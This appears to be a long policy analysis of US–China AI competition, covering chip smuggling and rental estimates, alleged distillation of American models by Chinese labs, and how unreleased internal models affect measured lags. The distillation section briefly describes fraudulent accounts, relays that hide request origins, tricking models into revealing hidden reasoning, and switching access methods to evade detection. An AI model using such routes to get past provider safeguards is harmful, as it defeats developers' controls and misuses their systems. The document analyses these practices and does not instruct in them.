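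The estimate for 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The range is so wide because the calculation multiplies uncertain numbers. A later model that borrows from CNAS assumes that there were between 38 and 150 Chinese vendors in 2024 and that each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, while multiplying the two high figures gives 1.8 million. A simulation rarely draws two extreme values together, but it can still produce a long tail of very large totals.

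CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. For the compute used to run finished models, the range was 1% to 30%, with a median of 6%. Smuggling would hardly affect what China could train if the share were 1%, but would be one of its main sources of training compute if the share were 40%. Someone making a worst-case estimate could correctly cite CNAS for the 40% figure.

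Later estimates draw on more evidence. ChinaTalk used a similar simulation for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100e. The median had been 240,000 until American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, so a single case raised it by 30%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One estimate starts with chips that disappeared on their way to legitimate buyers, and the other with chips on sale inside China. Since a smuggled chip normally has to pass through both stages, the two estimates should roughly agree.

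The first method begins with publicly alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two of them, Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that. Both figures are uncertain. The Supermicro indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, and the Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lowers its estimate to allow for such doubts, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It puts the detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Across that range, 100,000 detected chips could imply a total of anywhere from 125,000 to a million.

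This method gave a median of about 530,000 H100e through 2025, and the resale method gave about 700,000. Combining them gave a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

The range for 2024 has narrowed. According to Epoch AI's comparison, CNAS's 90% range ran from 17,000 to 772,000 chips, a factor of 45, while Epoch AI's own runs from 66,000 to 440,000, a factor of less than seven. Some of this improvement comes from averaging the two methods, which helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Both methods rely on press reports and probably count some of the same chips. For the whole period, each method on its own still gives a range whose top is nine or ten times its bottom.

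Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The mismatch is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, although countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched for individual shipments and found only 50 that were diverted between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over about six months. The Supermicro case alone is nearly 190 times as large as those 50 shipments, so finding few diverted chips in open records is weak evidence that few were diverted.

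### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk calls its estimate of rented chips "the mother of all uncertainties". Customs records can show which country a chip went to, and company accounts may show who owns it, but a customer in a third country can use it over the internet. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway from the British company Nscale and provided nearly 75% of Nscale's sales in 2025 (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, citing the Financial Times). Nscale's filing for its stock market listing did not name ByteDance. An analyst who counted chips by location or ownership would assign these to Norway or Britain rather than China.

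Other deals are larger. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) cites another Financial Times report that Tencent will use 6,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s in Indonesia. The House Select Committee describes reports of about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia for ByteDance. A B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so this project alone comes to about 90,000 H100e. American rules generally permit such rentals, so the firms have less reason for secrecy than smugglers do, but they don't have to name their customers publicly.

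It can also be hard to tell who is using chips inside China. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on documents showing that Moonshot AI had signed a deal to rent 32 servers in China with Nvidia's B300s, which are banned there. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). If they are genuine, a search of Moonshot's purchases would have missed these servers.

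ChinaTalk estimated a range of sizes for each known foreign data centre that serves Chinese companies, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones. The multiplier is largely a guess. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

The size of the rental market, however, limits how much compute Chinese customers could be renting. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. ChinaTalk's central estimate would give Chinese customers about a ninth of those 9 million, and its high estimate a fifth. They cannot have rented several times more without taking up most of the market.

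Sources disagree about how useful chips rented abroad are for training. ChinaTalk thinks the delay in communicating with distant data centres probably rules out large training runs. This is doubtful because the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other, and a reader raised a similar objection in the article's comments. The House Select Committee also cites reports that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. An upper estimate of what China can train should therefore include rented chips. They are less suitable for a covert project because the foreign provider knows how many chips the customer is renting and can cut off access.

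### How wrong the total could be

ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is almost exactly the sum of the low ends of its four component estimates and the sum of their high ends. This method is cautious because, if the four errors were independent, they would be unlikely to all point the same way. A standard approximation for combining independent errors would give a narrower range of about 2.2 to 4 million. But these errors are not fully independent. Some partly cancel, since a chip missing from a data centre in Malaysia may have been smuggled to China, but then it cannot also be available to rent in Malaysia. Others could reinforce each other, because someone who underestimates how well Chinese buyers conceal their purchases will probably underestimate both smuggling and renting.

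A separate estimate gives ChinaTalk's total some support. One of its writers counted the supply of chips, while another worked out how much compute China would need to train and serve its known models. They did not compare notes until they had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Even so, ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, which is much looser than its own 90% range. Its total without rented chips is about 9% of world sales, close to Epoch AI's customs data, which suggest that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. This agreement is weaker evidence because ChinaTalk took many of its figures from Epoch AI.

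Some published totals are only lower bounds. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared national computing capacity using only verified systems, and warned that its Chinese figures were lower bounds because so little information was available. An analyst who took such a figure as the likely total would underestimate China's capacity.

The high ends of the estimates add up to about 5.5 million H100e, about twice the central estimate. This sum uses Epoch AI's high figure for smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's and includes the 400,000 H200s as if all had arrived. The low ends add up to a little over 60% of the central estimate. China's true total is therefore plausibly between about 0.6 and 2 times the central estimate, and a total three times as high as the central estimate would require a source of chips that nobody has identified.

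If a rival has twice as many chips as outsiders think, the extra chips add about as much effective compute as four to eight months of algorithmic progress. A worst-case estimate that doubles both the chip count and algorithmic efficiency quadruples the rival's estimated effective compute.

Old errors in counting a rival's chips also shrink as a share of the world total as the industry grows. Global sales of AI computing power double about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A hidden stock of one million H100e would have been about 5% of everything sold by the end of 2025. If Nvidia sells 23 million more H100e in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, that stock will be little more than 2% of everything sold by the end of that year. To maintain its hidden share, a rival would have to keep acquiring chips in secret at a growing rate, which would give outsiders more chances to notice.

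### What goes into a ratio

People debating policy usually reduce these totals to a single ratio between the United States and China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected in late 2026 that the five largest American developers would have about ten times the compute of the five largest Chinese ones, and that the ratio for national use would be nearer 8 to 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1. Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 10% in China gives about the same ratio.

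These figures are sensitive to what one counts, even though they look close. Epoch AI's shares are based on where chips are located. If Chinese companies rent another 5% of the world's compute from outside both countries, as ChinaTalk's central estimate implies, then the ratio of 72 to 10 becomes 72 to 15, or about 5 to 1, with no newly discovered chips. If China's total including rentals were then twice as large, the United States would still be ahead by about 2.4 to 1. Reaching that ratio requires the most alarming assumption at each step.

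### Why a chip count differs from a missile count

In some ways, outsiders know more about China's chips than American agencies knew about Soviet missiles before they had satellite photographs. In February 1960, most agencies' forecast of the Soviet missile force for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, while estimates of China's chip total could plausibly be off by about a factor of two. The agencies had to guess what Moscow wanted to build, but chip analysts can start from the output of a few companies. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from TSMC or, in China, from SMIC, and most of their memory comes from three firms. A smuggler can hide where an Nvidia chip went, but Nvidia still has to make it and report the revenue. In the Sophgo case, a buyer deceived TSMC for a time, but once researchers had found one of the dies, outsiders could estimate how many TSMC had made.

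However, counting chips will not become as exact as counting missiles did. Soviet launch sites stayed in place and had one purpose, so photographs from the Corona satellites could settle the total in 1961. No photograph could do that for chips, which are small enough to relabel as toys and can be resold or shared among many customers. The same chip can also run a shopping app in the morning and train a model at night.

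The total is also a poor guide to the size of any one project. If China has 2.8 million H100e, a project with 5% of them has 140,000 and one with half has 1.4 million. That tenfold difference is much larger than the uncertainty in the total. Analysts in Beijing have the same problem with American companies. Five large American firms own about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and divide much of it among their own products and outside customers.

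The total can rule out very large hidden projects. On these figures, a secret Chinese effort with five million H100e is close to impossible, because it would need nearly every chip in even the highest estimate, including those that visibly serve the public. A project with 100,000 H100e would use less than 4% of the central estimate, far too little to show up as a discrepancy, but it would still have nearly 50 times as many chips as the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

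## How distillation blurs the evidence

In distillation, a developer trains its model on examples written by another model. When a Chinese developer uses an American model this way, American servers do the computing needed to write the examples, so a count of the Chinese developer's chips leaves that computing out. Distillation also makes published models harder to interpret, because a high test score does not show how much of the model's ability came from the developer's own research.

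### From queries to a trained model

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible output. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough for that, so competitors have to train on the text it produces, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains.

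The developer first collects prompts, perhaps a million programming or science problems. It sends them to the teacher through ordinary accounts or, if the teacher's owner does not serve its country, through a relay that hides where the requests come from. The most useful outputs include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. Many American companies hide this reasoning, but users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it. The developer discards the poor answers and uses supervised fine-tuning to train the student to predict the good ones, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The teacher can also remove errors from the developer's existing data or grade the student's attempts at a problem, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

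Distillation replaces only part of the student's training and doesn't give the developer the teacher's weights. Reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning. The student tries problems with checkable answers, and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. The student has to learn from its own attempts, so another model can't produce them, and producing them takes most of the computing at this stage. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at Zyphra, an AI developer that itself distils other models, describes copied data as mostly a starting point and credits reinforcement learning with the large gains.

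Researchers have often seen training on a teacher model's outputs make a student model worse, and the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. But a student can also overtake its teacher. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, mainly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

### Strength or theft

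DeepSeek's low reported costs alarmed both those who believed them and those who did not. A strong model can likewise cause alarm whatever its origins, because analysts can report it as a sign of the rival's strength if they think the rival built it alone, or as theft if they think much of it was copied.

However, the two explanations imply different futures. A developer with home-grown ability will keep improving even if the leader cuts off access, might eventually overtake the leader, and could secretly have a better model. A developer that depends on copying needs a teacher model that is still available and ahead of its own. It would also struggle to keep a large project secret, because it would have to send millions of queries to its rival's servers. It could avoid that by running an open-weight teacher on its own chips, but then it would be learning from a model that anyone can study.

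Evidence of copying should lower an estimate of what the rival could do alone. If a rival is six months behind and copying saved it four months, it would have been ten months behind without copying. An analyst who credits the whole model to the rival's own work and then adds copying as a further source of hidden capability counts those four months twice.

### The alleged scale

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of distilling its models, and Anthropic made the same accusation on 23 February, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used third-party routers to get around its restrictions, Just Security reports. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its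 models' reasoning.

Anthropic gave the most detail. In February it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The table converts these counts into tokens, using Interconnects' assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

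| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Implied tokens | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding by AI agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | Software engineering, long tasks |

CNAS says that even a third of the February total would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the supervised fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. On Interconnects' assumption, a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. The three companies' shares were very unequal, and DeepSeek's would be smaller than the R1 dataset. Moonshot's would be 5 to 13 times the size of that dataset but less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3.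 A collection of that size could change how a developer fine-tunes a model but could not replace pre-training.

These are the accusers' own counts, and they could be too low or too high. Anthropic may see little or nothing of how customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, so it could have missed a lot of distillation there. It also had to judge which exchanges were attempts at distillation, and it might have counted ordinary use, such as a programmer at a Chinese company using a relay only to get help with code.

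On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. He accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" that used proxy accounts and tricks to get past AI models' safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also wrote that the resulting models do not match the full performance of the originals and appear comparable only on selected benchmarks. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai took the memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's progress.

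In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published a longer study, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. SCSP added up Anthropic's two disclosures to get a total of more than 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, but did not measure the traffic itself. It presented these figures alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025.

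SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", and the dates further weaken the connection. Alibaba's alleged exchanges, almost two-thirds of the total, took place in spring 2026, after the chart ends, so they cannot explain why the gap narrowed before then.

### Where Kimi K3 came from

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 thought the benchmark results supported that claim only if taken at face value. A joint test by the American and British governments put K3 about six months behind in cyber skills. K3 scored 158 on the Epoch index, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

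Six days after the release, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, as Chiacu reported for Reuters. He described an internal Moonshot platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. AI researchers who objected to the accusation pointed out that he had given no evidence for it, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. A White House official may well know things he cannot publish, so his statement is some evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. China's denial is even weaker evidence, because its commerce ministry would probably have denied the charge whether or not it was true. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary, notes that the ministry flatly rejected the charge while arguing that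 distillation is widespread in both countries.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. By scaling01's dates, the interval was 37 days. Either is too short for Moonshot to have pre-trained and refined a model of this size after Fable came out, so Fable cannot be the source of most of K3's ability. But Kratsios had not alleged that it was. Moonshot could have added Fable's outputs during the last weeks of fine-tuning, and a competitor can start collecting outputs quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Xian's post also doesn't rule out that Moonshot used older Claude models.

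K3 often calls itself Claude. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, senior fellow Chris McGuire cites this as a sign of distillation. A student model trained to predict Claude's text can pick up its name along with its reasoning. But a model might also pick up the name from the many Claude conversations on the public internet. Suppose 80% of models distilled from Claude had this habit, compared with 20% of models that were not distilled but had trained on such conversations. The likelihood ratio would be 4, enough to raise a 50% suspicion of distillation to 80%.

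That is fairly good evidence that Moonshot used Claude, but almost none that it used Fable. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude in January, months before Fable was public. Moonshot could have kept the old training data or trained K3 partly on the earlier model's outputs. McGuire also mentions strong similarities between the language of K3 and Fable. These would be evidence that Moonshot used Fable only if K3 resembled Fable more closely than older Claude models. Researchers can test this because Moonshot published K3's weights.

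Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300s, which the United States bars Chinese companies from buying, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Others soon left out the word "likely". A news site ran the headline *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), and nine days after Kratsios's post, McGuire said the White House had stated that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

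Both accusations can be true, but the more computing power Moonshot had, the less it needed Claude to reach K3's level. Based on the published evidence, Moonshot probably trained K3 on some text from Claude, directly or through an earlier Kimi model. There is no proof that it used Fable, and nobody outside Moonshot can say how much weaker K3 would have been without copying.

### How much of the gap copying explains

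CNAS argues that distillation must be helping the companies that use it, because they compete in one of China's toughest markets and have put a lot of work into it. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". China also has relatively few firms that sell expert-written training data, which would make copied data more valuable. Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved some publicly available models on particular benchmarks.

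These are good reasons to think that distillation helps, but they are weaker evidence of how much it helps, because copied data is cheap enough that a company would be sensible to collect it for even a modest gain. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* suggests that Anthropic's February list named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax because independent laboratories struggle to get good data. The later accusation against Alibaba, a very large company with many sources of data, fits that explanation poorly.

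Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who writes Interconnects, doubts that copying is crucial to the Chinese laboratories' later-stage training. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model, but the much larger collections by Moonshot and MiniMax could have produced a meaningful improvement. He thinks the effect is shrinking because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that Fable probably had no impact on K3, given K3's timing. He expects copying to help most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics problems.

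Lambert has a stake in the question, since his institute builds open models partly from other models' outputs. Anthropic has a larger one, because it sells the model that it says others are copying. The two sides are still closer than the accusations suggest. McGuire, who wants to cut China off from American computing power, accepts that distillation replaces only part of the training process. They disagree about how large that part is, and nobody has measured it. A laboratory could measure it directly only by training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model.

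### Tests that could tell the two apart

Outsiders can look for signs that distinguish copying from home-grown ability. The most promising is how fast Chinese developers match a model withheld from the public, as Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They could not send it millions of queries, so if they had matched it as fast as they matched public models, direct copying could not have been the reason.

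At the end of July, at least three months later, McGuire was describing open-weight models at the level of Mythos as still to come. This barely supports the view that Chinese developers need a teacher model. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, because a developer working entirely alone, at the four-month average lag that Epoch AI measured, would not have matched Mythos by July either. Fable was public by 1 July, which gave Chinese developers a new and very capable teacher, so their later progress is not a clean test of whether they need one.

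If a Chinese model had matched Mythos in May or June, that would have been strong evidence of home-grown ability. If a company withheld a model for longer, even a late match would be informative, though companies tend to withhold unusually capable models, which would take longer to match anyway.

Cutting off access is a broader version of the same test. If copying matters a lot, the lag should grow once American companies close the fraudulent accounts. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. But its headline lists export controls alongside the crackdown on distillation, so a longer lag would not show which of the two had caused it. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. A week later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the newest Kimi model 93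 days behind. A crackdown might also take effect slowly, because Chinese developers can still learn from open-weight models that others have already trained on Claude's outputs.

Another test is whether the models fail on new kinds of task. A student model that had only imitated its teacher should do well on familiar problems and badly on unfamiliar ones, as Kratsios implied in NSTM-4. CNAS finds that Chinese models come closer to American ones on practical coding tests than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. It concedes that the same pattern would appear if Chinese companies had put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for. Lambert offers another innocent explanation, that Chinese laboratories treat benchmarks differently and so look closer to the frontier than they are. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites exceptions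 to the pattern, such as the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

Traces of the source model, such as a borrowed name or a distinctive style, are the easiest evidence to collect. They show that some copying happened but not how much it helped, since a few thousand examples might teach a student model to call itself Claude without making it any better at mathematics. American companies' records of who sent which prompts are better evidence. If Anthropic published the dates and subjects of Moonshot's queries, outsiders could check whether K3 was unusually good at those subjects.

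### What would happen if the leader slowed down

Some American AI leaders now want to slow the development of the most powerful models to allow more time for safety work. A common objection is that China would catch up. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argued on 1 December that the current lag cannot settle whether it would. To work out what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down, they separate home-grown capability, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The blogger mtslive makes the related point that a laboratory relying on American models to keep up would not necessarily take the lead if those models stopped improving.

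A simple calculation shows how much this matters. While the lag is steady, the rival makes one month of progress every month. Let s be the share of that progress that it copies from the leader, and suppose the leader slows to a fraction r of its former speed. The copied share slows down too, so the rival's new speed is (1 − s) + s × r. The gap then closes at the difference between the two speeds:

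months until the rival catches up = lag / ((1 − r) × (1 − s))

The table assumes a six-month lag and a leader that slows to half speed.

| Share of the rival's progress that is copied | Months until it catches up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12 |
| 25% | 16 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 75% | 48 |

The calculation assumes that copied progress slows as soon as the leader does. But the rival could keep learning from the leader's existing models for a while, so it would catch up somewhat sooner. Smuggled chips should be counted with home-grown capability, even though they come from the United States, because they work just as well after American companies slow down. If the leader used the extra time to improve security and stop distillation altogether, the rival would lose the copied share of its progress and take longer to catch up.

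Home-grown ability is therefore the more dangerous possibility for someone deciding whether to slow down, while copying is more dangerous for someone deciding how much to spend on blocking fraudulent accounts. An official who says that China is close only because it copies, and also that it would soon overtake an America that slowed down, has to explain how China could do so with its home-grown ability alone.

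## What unreleased models hide

Most published figures for the gap between rivals, including the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured, compare released models. A released model shows only the minimum a developer has achieved, because the developer may already be using a stronger one internally. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model it offered to any customer. Staff used both models heavily for coding, generating data and running long tasks, and the company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

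Outsiders can also underestimate a model that is on public sale. Anthropic explained at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead when safeguards detect a request about hacking, biology or distillation. An outsider who tested Fable's hacking skills would mostly have measured those of Opus 4.8. A developer can also let its own staff run a model with far more computing power per question than customers would pay for.

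### From first internal use to release

OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for roughly six months before releasing it in 2023. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that the period of internal use before release has since become shorter. Their example is GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks before its release in 2025, though OpenAI may have been using it for longer.

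Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented history. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. The public learned of the model 30 days later, on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally left in an unsecured, searchable data store. The company confirmed that it was testing its most capable model yet with a few customers.

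On 7 April Anthropic officially announced the model and published its test results, but gave access only to selected partners. Other outsiders could read the results but not verify them. They could not test a model of this class until 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. The company later suspended and then restored access to Fable, which may be why the Moonshot employee Randy Xian dated its release to 1 July.

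OpenAI gave more warning of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and would slow its development, and that it told the White House about the delay. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had convinced the company by 1 September that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later.

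| Model | Earliest documented date or stage | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | In-house use, 2022 | 2023, general | About 6 months |
| GPT-5 | Outside testing, 2025 | 2025, general | At least 3 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | In-house use, 24 February 2026 | 7 April, partners only | 6 weeks |
| Fable 5 | Same date, for Mythos Preview | 9 June, general | 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's announcement, 7 August 2026 | 3 September, general | At least 27 days |
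| Model 2 | In-house use by 15 July 2026 | None planned | Open-ended |

Outsiders were slightly less than 15 weeks behind on Fable 5, because the version that staff used in February was an early one. The figure for Astra is certainly too low, since OpenAI had been training the model for some time before it said anything. In both cases the company held the model back partly because the model was good at hacking, so the intervals are likely to be longest for the models that most worry a rival's planners.

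In autumn 2026 outsiders also learned about internal models from their discoveries. On 5 October Alman and Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published later that month, Anthropic reported that on 16 October an internal Claude model had found the core of another major result with no human input. Outsiders can use results like these to raise their minimum estimate of what the company has, but not to work out how long staff had been using the model or how good it was at anything else.

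### How hidden intervals change the lag

If both sides hold their models back for equally long, the lag between their releases is the true lag. Otherwise it needs a correction:

true lag = lag between releases + leader's hidden interval − rival's hidden interval

When two developers release comparable models four months apart, the true lag depends on how long each held its model back. If the leader waited three and a half months, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos-class model, and the rival waited one, the true lag is six and a half months. If those intervals are reversed, it is a month and a half. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec says in The Cipher Brief that China has models that are not public, so the actual gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest."

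The formula also shows how long a rival would have to hold back its models to be secretly level with the leader. If the rival's releases lag by four months and the leader waits three and a half months to release a model, the rival would have to wait seven and a half months. That is longer than any American developer in the table waited with a model that eventually came out. If the leader waited only one month, the rival would have to wait five, which is less time than OpenAI took to release GPT-4.

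Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months in the Freeman Spogli Institute interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, soon after Kimi K3 came out. Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, guessed about six. Both figures are higher than Epoch AI's four months. Chhabra and Baker might well have counted from the day their companies' staff started using unreleased models, but neither explained how they had measured the lead. Their knowledge would help with only the American side of the correction, because they can't see what Chinese companies are holding back.

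The correction fails for a model that is never released, because its hidden interval has no end. Outsiders then have to estimate how large the model's lead is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi calculates from Anthropic's figures that Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on the company's internal capability index, or about a month of progress. He suspects this understates the lead, because the index rewards a broad range of skills that Anthropic may not have given a model meant for its own research.

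### What Chinese developers may be holding back

Dates of first internal use are much harder to find for Chinese models. When DeepSeek released V4, it acknowledged a lag of three to six months behind the best American models, according to The Cipher Brief. This is weak evidence about what DeepSeek had in-house, because a company with a better unreleased model might have written the same thing.

Commercial pressure favours early release. Baker suggests that a large company such as Alibaba may give its models away to attract customers to its cloud and other businesses, while smaller laboratories charge for convenient access to theirs. Neither strategy works with a secret model. Chips are also scarce. Chhabra said that the companies behind Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 were already struggling to serve all their users. Chips that run a secret model for staff can't serve customers, whereas publishing a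 model's weights lets other people run it on their own hardware.

The state may instead press companies to hold models back. Chhabra finds it hard to imagine that the Communist Party will never worry about allowing the release of models with hacking abilities, or later biological ones. Perez notes that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent operate under significant government oversight. Export rules could also delay releases. In October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempt technology that is already public, which might encourage some companies to publish sooner.

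Short intervals seem more likely for the Chinese models released so far. It is less safe to assume them for future models, because the reasons for secrecy become stronger as models become more dangerous, and because Anthropic already sees signs that Chinese companies are keeping their best models private.

### When a hidden model helps to build the next one

A secret model that only answers questions gives its owner an advantage that shrinks as rivals catch up, but one that speeds up research can increase that advantage. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release such models, because competitors could use them too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 people clearly addressed whether companies would release these models. Half expected companies to keep them in-house, and a fifth expected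 public release. One participant thought companies would keep the full model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it.

The lead grows faster the more the hidden model outperforms the models rivals can use. Suppose public models make research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the hidden model makes it 1.7 times as fast. The owner then works about 13% faster than its rivals and gains roughly 1.6 months on them in a year. If the hidden model made the owner twice as fast as its rivals, it would gain twelve months in a year. Either gain could increase over time if each hidden model helped build a better one.

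Anthropic has published several measures of such use that give very different impressions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that the company merged into its products. Yet Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). These statements can all be true, because someone who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

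Anthropic has little evidence for its judgement about research speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because its models had become too capable for most of the tests. In April Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's unusually large gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

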